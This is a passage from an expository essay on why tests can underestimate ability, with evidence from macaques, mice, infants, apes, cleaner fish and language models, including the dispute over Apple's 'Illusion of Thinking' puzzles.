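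More anxious macaques were less willing to cooperate in a learning test and scored lower on it in *Effects of trait anxiety on performance of socially housed monkeys* (Toxopeus, Sterck and colleagues, 2005). The study judged the anxiety of 14 long-tailed macaques by how long each went on reacting to a loud noise. In the test, they had to find out which choice brought a reward, then switch when the experimenters changed it. The more anxious monkeys also paid less attention, which may explain their low scores without any effect of anxiety on learning itself. The link appeared only in monkeys that were new to experiments, so practice may reduce it.

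The link between boldness and test scores in apes is harder to interpret. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. They separately recorded how readily each subject approached new objects, people and rewards. Bolder apes did better on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but not on social tasks. Shy apes may have been too nervous to show what they knew. But bold apes may explore more in daily life and so learn more about objects, in which case the test measured a real difference in ability.

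Shyness does not explain the difference between the species. The children got 74% of the social trials right and the apes only 33% to 36%, although the children were the shyest of the three groups. Boldness also does not help every primate. Schubiger and colleagues cite work in which shy ruffed lemurs did better than bold ones on social tasks, and temperament made no difference to the scores of baboons and long-tailed macaques. A tester therefore cannot correct for timidity with one standard adjustment.

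Fear of one object can also look like slow learning. *Personality and social environment predict cognitive performance in common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* describes a test in which marmosets had to learn whether a large or a small object brought a reward. Those rewarded for choosing the large object took considerably longer to learn, possibly because they were reluctant to approach or touch it. The researchers could notice the difference because they had rewarded other marmosets for choosing the small object.

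### Lifting mice by the tail or in a tunnel

Experiments show that a few seconds of handling can make a large difference to how mice perform in tests. Laboratory staff usually pick mice up by the tail, which makes them anxious. *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing* (Gouveia and Hurst, 2017) compared this with two gentler methods, guiding the mouse into a plastic tunnel from its home cage and scooping it up in cupped hands. The study used 48 female BALB/c mice, a relatively anxious strain, with 16 in each group. Before the test, the mice had been handled by their assigned method only during five cage cleanings, for about two seconds each time.

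The test measured whether a mouse could tell the urine of two males apart. Female mice normally find male urine attractive. Each mouse had three five-minute trials in an open arena with a sample from one male, separated by breaks. In the fourth trial, the sample came from a different male. A mouse that remembers the first smell should sniff less by the third trial, and it should sniff more in the fourth if it notices the change.

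All 15 tunnel-handled mice that completed the test sniffed longer in the fourth trial than in the third, and they were the only group to reliably show both the decline and the recovery. The 16 tail-handled mice did not reliably show either, and in each trial most of them never sniffed the urine. Cupped mice noticed the change better than tail-handled mice, but varied more.

The scoring makes avoidance look like inability. A mouse that never approaches the urine sniffs for zero seconds in both trials, so the difference between its sniffing times is zero, the same as for a mouse that sniffs both samples equally long because it cannot tell them apart. An experimenter who looked only at the difference might conclude that the tail-handled mice could not distinguish the males, when most of them had never smelled the samples up close.

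Gouveia and Hurst also combined several behaviours into an exploration score. Mice that explored more did better on the test, and once the analysis included this score, the handling method had no further effect. This fits the idea that tail handling lowered performance by discouraging exploration. However, part of the relationship between exploration and performance is automatic, because the exploration score included time spent sniffing the urine.

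A second experiment with 32 mice tested whether getting used to the arena could make up for tail handling. Half of the tail-handled and half of the tunnel-handled mice spent ten minutes in the empty arena just before the test. This made them investigate the first sample more, and tail-handled mice responded to the test only if they had spent this time in the arena. But the extra time did not improve the response to the new male's urine in the fourth trial, which remained much weaker in tail-handled mice. The experimenters had to lift each mouse again for every trial, and repeated tail lifts may have cancelled the benefit of a familiar arena.

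The effect may be much smaller in other mice. Meyer, Gottschalk and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of evidence for a consistent differential impact of tail and tunnel*, handled mice of two other strains once a week for ten weeks, with 26 or 27 animals per method in each strain. They found few differences, and these did not all favour the tunnel. In one strain, tunnel-handled mice spent more time investigating the experimenter's hand and a new scent, but also had higher levels of stress hormone products in their droppings. In the other, tail-handled mice spent more time in the bright half of a box, usually a sign of less anxiety. In the test most like the urine task, mice could choose between a familiar mouse and an unfamiliar one. Tail-handled mice of one strain preferred the unfamiliar mouse more strongly than tunnel-handled mice did, and the other strain showed no difference.

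Gouveia and Hurst chose an anxious strain and a task that required mice to cross open ground, so their result is better evidence of how large the effect can be than of its usual size. The experimenters also knew how each mouse had been handled, but this is unlikely to explain why most tail-handled mice never sniffed the urine.

### Choking under pressure

People sometimes choke under pressure, performing below their ability because a lot depends on the result. Kickers in American professional football made 75% of regular-season field goals from 40 to 55 yards between 2001 and 2019. They made 66% when a successful kick in the last two minutes would have tied or won the game. Late kicks may be harder for other reasons, so an experiment is more informative.

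In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (2021), Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues trained three rhesus monkeys to move a cursor quickly to a small target and hold it there. A cue before each reach showed whether the reward would be small, medium, large or jackpot. The jackpot was ten times the medium reward and came up in only 5% of trials. When the monkeys could choose between two targets, they always took the jackpot, which shows that they understood the cues. The table gives the change in each monkey's success rate, in percentage points.

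| Monkey | From small to large reward | From large reward to jackpot |
|---|---|---|
| N | +8.0 | −25.2 |
| F | +8.1 | −9.6 |
| E | +24.5 | −17.2 |

If the extra elicitation e is a jackpot instead of a large reward, the gap G(e) is negative, and for monkey N it is −25 points. Monkey N did much worse with the jackpot than with the smallest reward, monkey F did about the same, and monkey E did somewhat better. An experimenter who had compared only those two rewards would have drawn a different conclusion for each monkey, and would have missed that all three did best with rewards in between.

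Further experiments with monkey E separated the size of the jackpot from its rarity. The rare jackpot lowered success by 14 to 15 points. In the same sessions, an equally rare large reward lowered it by about 4 points, and a jackpot as common as the other rewards lowered it by about 4.5. Neither of these smaller drops was statistically reliable. The experiments used only one animal, but they suggest that a rare prize lowers success more than a common one of the same size.

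The monkeys choked partly because they were too careful. With a jackpot at stake, the fast first part of the reach covered less of the distance and the slow final approach took longer, so they more often ran out of time or stopped short. This caution should do less harm in a test without a time limit. However, monkey F also choked on a task where it had to steer along a path but didn't have to hurry, and monkey E often moved before the signal, which looks more like impulsiveness.

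Capuchin monkeys did not choke as consistently. Sosnowski, Benítez and Brosnan (2022), in *Endogenous cortisol correlates with performance under pressure on a working memory task*, trained 20 capuchins to look at a picture on a screen and pick it out again after a delay. The monkeys learned that on a blue background the delay was five seconds instead of one, and a correct answer earned three food pellets instead of one. In the test, the experimenters kept the blue background and the larger reward but made the delay the same in all trials, so that task difficulty could not explain any remaining difference in performance.

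On average, the blue background made no difference, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. But individual monkeys differed reliably, with some doing worse on blue trials and others doing better. Monkeys with more of the stress hormone cortisol in their droppings tended to do worse under pressure, but cortisol explained little of the variation. In later work, capuchins doing a task that required a sequence of responses did fail more often under pressure, and cortisol was unrelated to their performance.

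In another experiment, capuchins did better when they could recognise a picture as familiar than when they had to hold it in working memory, but pressure was no more likely to lower their scores on one task than on the other. In the 2022 study, the larger reward may also have made the monkeys try harder on blue trials. With experience, they may have noticed that these trials were no longer harder, and so may have come to associate the background only with extra food and not with pressure.

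The effect of higher stakes depends on the task, the individual and how unusual the reward is, so these results don't support a simple rule that higher stakes bring out more ability, or less. Bitterman's method of testing at several levels of hunger also works here if testers use several sizes of reward and report each animal's results separately. A group average can hide the effect completely, as it did with the 20 capuchins.

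### Test anxiety in people

People who feel anxious about tests get somewhat lower scores. *Test anxiety in primary school children*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 53,617 children aged 5 to 12, found correlations of about −0.2 between test anxiety and achievement in both mathematics and literacy. Anxiety accounts for about 4% of the variation in achievement. On an IQ-style scale, children one standard deviation above the mean in anxiety would score about three points lower on average.

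Even this small difference need not be an elicitation gap, because two hypotheses predict the same negative correlation between anxiety and test scores. According to the interference hypothesis, worry takes up attention that the person needs for the questions, so the score underestimates their ability. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* contrasts this with the deficit hypothesis. On that hypothesis, people are anxious because they usually do badly on tests, and their low scores are accurate.

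Changing the pressure while keeping the questions the same can help show whether anxious students score badly because anxiety interferes with their performance or because they lack ability. In an experiment by Deffenbacher, described in *Does expressive writing or an instructional intervention reduce the impacts*, students solved difficult anagrams. Some heard beforehand that the task measured intelligence, while others heard only that it was hard and that nobody expected them to do well. In this and several other older experiments, highly anxious students did as well as calm ones, or better, when the pressure was low. These results support interference, because a change of instructions would not remove a lack of ability.

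By contrast, *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance* (Theobald et al., 2022) found that anxiety no longer predicted students' results in real exams once the analysis accounted for how much they knew. Anxious students may have learned less beforehand, perhaps because anxiety made studying harder. If so, anxiety harmed them, but the exam did not underestimate what they knew on the day. This finding is compatible with the earlier evidence if interference mainly affects unfamiliar puzzles and matters less for material students have prepared.

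*Revisiting the Role of Worries* examined which aspects of test anxiety predict low scores in a large sample of university students. Worry did not help to predict scores once the analysis included the other aspects. Distracting thoughts and lack of confidence were more consistently related to low scores. But a student who finds mathematics difficult has reason to lack confidence in it, so this finding does not settle which hypothesis is right. None of these correlations justifies adding points to an anxious person's score.

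### Stereotype threat

Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. In 1995 the psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson reported that, after adjusting for earlier test scores, Black students at Stanford University did worse on a difficult verbal test if they had been told it measured their ability. If the effect is general, ordinary testing conditions create a larger elicitation gap for some groups than for others, which distorts comparisons between them.

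Later studies have given much weaker support for stereotype threat. In 2015 Flore and Wicherts combined studies of girls and mathematics and found a small average effect, but also signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. With Mulder, they then ran an experiment on more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, and a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. Girls who encountered the stereotype before a mathematics test did no worse than other girls. This experiment is stronger evidence than many small studies that journals may have selected for their results. It covers only one subject, one country and one way of raising the stereotype, so it does not rule out an effect elsewhere, but a tester should not assume that stereotype threat explains a group's low scores.

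### Calmer tests

The easiest precaution for animals is to change how handlers move them to the test. Tunnel handling needs little equipment but takes longer. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, moving a pair of mice took about 40 seconds by tunnel and 10 by tail. Letting animals spend ten minutes in the empty arena also helps some of them. Social animals also need time to get used to being alone, because separation from the group raises their heart rate and cortisol.

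Longer preparation does not necessarily improve performance much. Rosenberger, Simmler and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of goats in a detour and a problem-solving test*, divided 108 goats into three equal groups for 44 sessions over four to five months. One group did cognitive tests and earned food from the experimenter, another received the food without any tests, and each goat in the third spent time alone with the experimenter in the arena. When the goats later had to walk around a barrier and open a lidded container, the groups did not differ notably. This suggests that food from the experimenter and months of practice on other tests add little to basic habituation. The experiment does not show whether habituation itself is necessary, because all the goats had become used to the arena, to isolation and to a person nearby.

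Familiarity with people may help in other species. In a study that Schubiger and colleagues describe, orangutans with more human contact explored more and were better at using tools to get honey out of a wooden box. But some of them may have learned about tools from people, so reduced fear is only one possible reason.

Animals should be able to leave, and experimenters should decide in advance when to end a session. They should report the number of trials in which the animal approached the test material, and give its score in those trials separately. On the urine test, a mouse that never sniffed would then count as untested, not as unable to tell the smells apart. Rewards should be large enough to interest the animal but should not include a rare jackpot, unless the experimenters want to study pressure.

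A tester can measure people's anxiety and then give them all the same questions, telling a random half that the questions are practice and the rest that they are an important test. If the practice label raises anxious people's scores more than calm people's, pressure was hiding some of the anxious people's ability. If anxious and calm people both do worse with the practice label, they probably tried less hard.

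## Confusion about the task and demands unrelated to the skill

A calm subject that wants the reward can still misunderstand what the tester is asking. It may also lack something the test requires besides the skill being tested, such as a good memory or steady hands. Such a requirement is called an auxiliary demand. If a subject has the skill but cannot meet the demand, the test produces a false negative.

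### Babies who do not search for hidden toys

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid toys under a cloth while babies watched. Babies younger than about nine months did not search for them, and Piaget concluded that they lacked object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. But to search, a baby must also remember the toy, pull the cloth away and reach. Many developmental psychologists now blame these demands for the failure, according to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk.

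*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) used a test that required only looking. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached it. In the other, the screen swung all the way back, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at this impossible event, although it repeated the movement they had grown tired of.

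However, infants may simply like to watch more movement. In 1999, Rivera, Wakeley and Langer left out the initial familiarisation and found that infants looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box in the way. A looking test doesn't require infants to search, but they can look longer for reasons unrelated to hidden objects.

Munakata and colleagues tested the action demand more directly in 1997. They taught seven-month-olds an action that brought a distant toy within reach, then put the toy behind either a transparent or an opaque screen. The babies retrieved it more often when they could see it. Since the action was the same in both cases, its difficulty does not explain the difference, though a poor memory for unseen objects might. In other experiments, five-month-olds reached for an object after the lights went out. The age Piaget gave is therefore probably too late, but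 it remains unclear how much babies understand before that age.

### Children who misread the question

In Piaget's number-conservation task, an adult shows a child two equal rows of counters. Once the child agrees that the rows have the same number, the adult spreads one row out and asks again. Most children under about six say that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that these children do not understand that rearranging objects leaves the number unchanged.

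McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974), in *Conservation accidents*, suspected that the adult's behaviour misled children, because an adult who deliberately rearranges a row and then repeats a question seems to expect a new answer. In their version, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped and disturbed the row, apparently by accident. They tested 80 children, mostly aged four to six. According to the figures usually quoted, about 16% passed the standard version and about 62% passed when the teddy had moved the row. Light, Buckingham and Robbins found an even larger difference in 1979, when an adult poured pasta shells into a container of another shape. Only 5% of the children said the amount was unchanged, but 70% did when the adult said the switch was because of a chipped rim.

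In the easier version, a child might answer "the same" without thinking about number, because an accident suggests that nothing important has happened. Moore and Frye tested this in 1986 by sometimes adding or removing an object, so that "the same" was wrong. Children then did worse after an apparent accident than after a deliberate change. Some of the improvement from 16% to 62% may therefore have come from children who ignored what the teddy did.

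To avoid repeating the question or hinting that the change was unimportant, the adult can ask about number only once, after the change. Samuel and Bryant did this in 1984 with 252 children aged about five to eight, and the children made fewer errors than in the standard version. The younger ones still made many more errors than the older ones. The wording of the standard test hid some children's understanding, but most of the children who failed it probably did so for other reasons.

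### Apes and the trap-tube

The trap-tube is a transparent horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in the floor. In the original version, the animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it inserts the stick at the wrong end, the food falls into the trap below the hole. Only one of four capuchins in a 1994 study and two of five chimpanzees in a 1995 study learned to avoid this, so researchers doubted that primates understand what a hole does.

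Apes normally pull food towards themselves, so pushing it away is awkward for them. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, gave ten apes a tube in which they could either push the food or rake it towards themselves. Nine preferred to rake. Two orangutans and one chimpanzee consistently avoided the trap, and they stopped avoiding it when the experimenters made it harmless by turning the tube upside down. The same three apes failed when they had to push the food out of the original tube.

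In *Chimpanzees solve the trap problem when the confound of tool-use is removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) let chimpanzees move the food with their fingers instead of a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap within 40 to 100 trials. Handling a stick may take up attention that the animal needs to avoid the trap. But only one of the eight transferred the solution to two new tasks that looked completely different. The others may have learned which visual features to avoid without understanding why food falls.

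Turning the tube upside down is a useful check, but it can mislead. The successful capuchin in the 1994 study kept avoiding the trap when it was harmless, which suggested that it had only learned a rule about where to put the stick. But Silva, Page and Silva reported in 2005 that adult humans often avoid a harmless trap too. Since an animal gets the food either way, one that understands the trap has little reason to change its habit. An ape that does change, as three did in the raking experiment, therefore provides better evidence than one that does not.

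### Question formats that hide what language models know

Small language models have a similar problem with the format of a question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They tested the same knowledge in a more demanding and a less demanding way. For grammar, the more demanding test showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct. The less demanding test asked no question and only compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences.

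A similar comparison measured how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the researchers either asked the models to produce the answer or compared the probabilities the models assigned to a few given answers. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the difference between the methods tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically reliable for grammar, word prediction and number patterns, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia family of models mostly did not follow this trend.

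Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at several points in its training. The less demanding method revealed both abilities earlier. A researcher who used only the more demanding method would conclude that the abilities emerged later in training, or only in larger models, even though part of what had emerged was the ability to cope with the method. The more demanding method also makes small models look further behind large ones than they are, because the elicitation gap is larger for small models.

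The puzzles show why an easier format can also give too much credit. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On such puzzles, the smallest models were slightly more likely to give the correct answer than the tempting one, but far more likely to give an unrelated answer than either. A choice between only the correct and tempting answers would have made them look better at avoiding the tempting mistake than the larger models, which could follow the puzzles well enough to make it.

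These models had not been further trained to follow instructions, so a question about grammar was a greater obstacle for them than for today's assistants. But format can still matter for larger systems. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Under the usual scoring, an answer counts only if every square is correct and the grid is in the requested format. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words, and judged it separately.

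The models did badly when they received the grids as images. In some cases, though, they stated the intended rule but failed to apply it, for example because they misjudged the grid's dimensions. Scoring only the finished grid would count such a case as a failure of abstract reasoning, when the obstacle was reading the image.

When the grids were written as numbers, one for each colour, the scores overestimated the models' grasp of the intended rules instead. The models solved many more puzzles, but when their grid was correct, the rule they stated was the intended one only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the unintended rules relied on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the colours. Mitchell, who worked on the study, reports that the stated rules almost always matched the models' grids, whether or not the grids were correct, which makes it more likely that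 the rules reflect how the models reached their answers.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they also began to write less working, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had limits in reasoning that more computation would not remove.

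Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had counted practical obstacles as failures of reasoning. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. Apple's researchers later dropped these cases, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed even with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

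The other objection was that long solutions do not fit in the answer. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to a puzzle with about 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the 255 moves needed for eight disks take up only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen therefore argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Early stopping cannot explain most of the failures, because a shortened answer should still be correct up to the point where it stops, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves.

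Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models were nearly always right, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. They did not have to write out all 32,767 moves, but the program is a textbook exercise that they could have reproduced from memory, so the result shows little about whether a model could work out the method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

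A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), removed the need for long answers by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. A puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model did well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

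*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models may have lost track of where the disks were. It connected two models to a program that carried out each move, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, often because they repeated the same moves in a loop. These were single runs of two models. The program removed the need to track the disks but probably added another demand, because the model had to find the next move from whatever position it had reached, whereas a model writing a complete solution can continue a familiar pattern.

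Apple's researchers had also tried giving the models the method. The failures occurred at about the same size, so the models' difficulty was not in discovering what to do. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, obtained a similar result with an explicit rule for each move, and asked whether small errors that build up over a long task could account for it. In their model, an answer is correct as long as the accumulated error stays below a threshold. If errors can occur in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy a on a task of length c reduces to

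a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r is the level of noise. With an invented r of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. It looks like a collapse, but nothing about the process changes at any particular length. The general formula fitted the three models' results on the Tower of Hanoi and most of the other tasks well. This makes accumulating error a plausible explanation, although a good fit does not prove that the errors arise in this way.

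Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a simpler task to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best of those that didn't write out their working fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. These models were more likely to make a mistake when earlier mistakes were visible in the conversation. Models that wrote out their working avoided this problem, and GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

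If errors build up, breaking the task into separate steps and checking each one should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gave each call to a model only the information needed for one move, and repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. This is evidence that models can carry out the moves, but it doesn't test whether they can plan them, because the designers had decided how to divide the task.

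Newer models fail at higher levels of difficulty, but some have improved more than others. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided complete failure at the fourth level of difficulty on the Tower of Hanoi. Access to tools can matter more than the choice of model. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that, on another set of long problems, leading models scored 88% when they could write and run code and 1% when they could not.

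The critics were right about the impossible puzzles and mostly wrong about the output limit. The models Apple tested still could not reliably get through the hundreds of moves in a larger Tower of Hanoi, even when given the method. Apple's researchers count carrying out long procedures as part of reasoning, whereas Sinha and colleagues treat it as a separate ability. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what the test was supposed to measure.

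### Two errors in judging language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways people underestimate language models by judging them on human terms. One, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always means the ability is missing. They say a model can have the ability and still fail because of auxiliary demands, too little computation during the test, or interference between its internal processes. In one experiment, a small network learned a general method for adding numbers on a clock face, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results until further training removed them.

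Comparisons with people are especially prone to this error. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' instructions, the models did as well as the people or better.

Researchers can disagree about which demands are auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and told people and models the new order. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf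 find this explanation plausible. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the skill. Critics could still argue that being good at analogies includes handling an unfamiliar order. Testing the counting separately would show whether it causes the failures, but researchers would still have to decide whether it is part of the skill.

The second error, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy because people do not use it. A model that uses an unusual method can add if the method works on new sums, which looking up memorised answers does not. By the same standard, a ConceptARC rule based on colour codes is valid if it still works when the experimenter assigns different numbers to the colours, even though no person would think of it.

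### Removing one demand at a time

In the experiments in this section, testers keep the skill the same, remove one demand and see whether the score rises. It helps to then put the demand back, as Mulcahy and Call did when they returned their successful apes to the pushing task. If the same subjects fail again, practice cannot explain their earlier success. It also helps to test the demand on its own. For example, a baby who cannot retrieve a toy from behind a transparent screen has a problem with the action, whatever it knows about hidden objects.

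The tester must then check that subjects without the skill cannot pass the easier version, which requires some trials in which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. For conservation, the accident should sometimes change the number of counters. For language models, the puzzle should have a solution they are unlikely to have memorised. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, by Rane and colleagues, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees were trained to pick the picture that matched a sample and got more than 90% right. Further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose instead of learning to match. Testing them with new pictures would have revealed this immediately.

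If removing a demand does not raise the score, that demand was probably not the main obstacle, unless the new version introduced another. Before running the tests, testers should therefore list what each version requires and decide which requirements belong to the skill. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a demand unrelated to the skill only after a subject they favour has failed to meet it.

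## Matching the task to situations where the skill is useful

A subject can understand a task, want to do well and meet all the task's other demands, and still fail because it uses the skill only in certain situations. A child who adds up prices correctly at a vegetable stall may get similar sums wrong on paper. Psychologists call this a problem of ecological validity, which today usually means how well a test resembles the situations where the subject normally uses the skill.

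### Two meanings of ecological validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the mid-twentieth century for something narrower, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the fact about the world that it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains this with the example of someone judging a stranger's age. If the cue is grey hair, its ecological validity is the correlation between grey hair and age. Brunswik called the correlation between grey hair and the observer's guesses cue utilization, and the match between the guesses and the real ages achievement. If grey hair is the only link between the guesses and age, then

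achievement = ecological validity × cue utilization

An observer may judge age badly because grey hair is an unreliable sign of it, or because they take little notice of hair. With invented values of 0.6 for the reliability of grey hair and 0.5 for the observer's use of it, achievement is their product, only 0.3. An observer who takes little notice of hair might still judge age well from voices, but a test with photographs would miss that.

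Brunswik also argued for representative design, in which psychologists sample situations as carefully as they sample people. As *Keep it real* explains, psychologists choose participants to represent a population but pick stimuli and tasks by hand. According to Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, the term "ecological validity" changed its meaning because later writers confused it with representative design. They complain that critics now dismiss experiments as ecologically invalid without explaining which situations the experiments should have resembled. An unfamiliar laboratory room suits a study of how children react to strange places, but not a study of how they behave at home. Holleman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to specify the context that interests them instead of appealing to "the real world".

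### Why a skill can depend on its context

Clark's nutcrackers are birds that bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. In tests of spatial memory they do better than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried seeds. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that natural selection often produces separate skills for separate problems, so abilities that go together in people need not go together in other species. They want researchers to test each species with situations and senses that matter to it. On this view, the object-choice task, in which a human points to hidden food, makes little sense as a test of apes.

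Learning can also tie a skill to a context. An animal that has practised a choice thousands of times with one set of cues may not notice that a new problem has the same structure. This dependence should be easier to overcome, because the tester can let the animal practise with the new cues.

A researcher can invent an ecological explanation for almost any failure after seeing the result, and the same is true of Macphail's contextual variables. Ecological explanations are more convincing when researchers use them to predict in advance which animals will pass.

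### Cleaner fish and the two-plate task

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites and mucus off other fish, called clients. It has more than 2,000 of these encounters a day. Some clients live nearby and have to wait their turn, while visitors swim off to another cleaner if they are not served right away. A cleaner that serves the visitor first can feed on both.

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this choice into a test. They offered an animal two plates that looked different but held the same food. If it ate from the "ephemeral" plate first, it could then eat from the "permanent" one, but if it started with the permanent plate, the experimenter took the ephemeral one away. The researchers reasoned that the fish should learn faster than the primates if experience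 of such choices mattered most, and that the primates should learn faster if having a large brain mattered most.

Each animal had up to ten sessions of ten trials. It passed if it chose correctly at least nine times in one session, or did nearly as well in two or three consecutive sessions. The experimenters then switched the plates' roles to test whether the animal could reverse its preference.

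| Animals | Passed the original task | Passed after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner fish | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner fish | 1 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Orangutans | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The adult fish passed the original task after a median of 4.5 sessions. An animal choosing at random would have about a one in seven chance of passing within ten sessions, so luck could explain the one successful juvenile but not six successes out of six. The capuchins and orangutans in the last column had first learned the original task with extra trials and a modified procedure.

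The task is hard because the first choice always brings the same food, and the consequence of a wrong choice appears only afterwards. The penalty for mistakes is also small. An animal that always chooses the correct plate gets two pieces per trial, but one that always goes to the left still averages one and a half. Most of the primates that failed settled on one side.

Adult fish meet visiting clients about three times as often as juveniles do, so the difference in their performance suggests that experience matters. But the juveniles may have been too immature to learn the task, and their test differed in location, plates and the time between trials. Salwiczek and colleagues propose testing adults that have grown up without having to choose between residents and visitors. They tested two adults of a related species that has less need to choose because it can follow its clients. One failed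 to learn within 200 trials, while the other learned in 70 but could not reverse its preference. These results fit the ecological explanation, but two fish are too few to support it.

The primates' poor results after the switch probably don't fairly measure their ability to reverse a choice. Apes are usually good at this, and some of these apes had done well on similar tasks. In the later sessions they hit or grabbed the trays and often refused to take part. The researchers had already shortened the wait between trials from five minutes to 90 seconds because the apes walked out when it was longer.

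### Versions redesigned for capuchins

Capuchins may care about the colour of food but not the colour of its plate. In the original test, plate colour and pattern perfectly indicated which food would disappear. In Brunswik's terms, the cue was valid, but the monkeys may have made little use of it. Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016), in *Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates*, used identical plates and coloured the food instead. In another version they hid the food, because primates find it hard to hold back when they can see food. The capuchins did better on both versions than on the original test, and the fish did equally well on all of them.

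The researchers also moved the task to a computer. Monkeys steered a cursor to one of two icons and received food from a machine. Overall, the monkeys did as well on the computerized versions as the fish had with plates, although several capuchins needed more than 100 trials.

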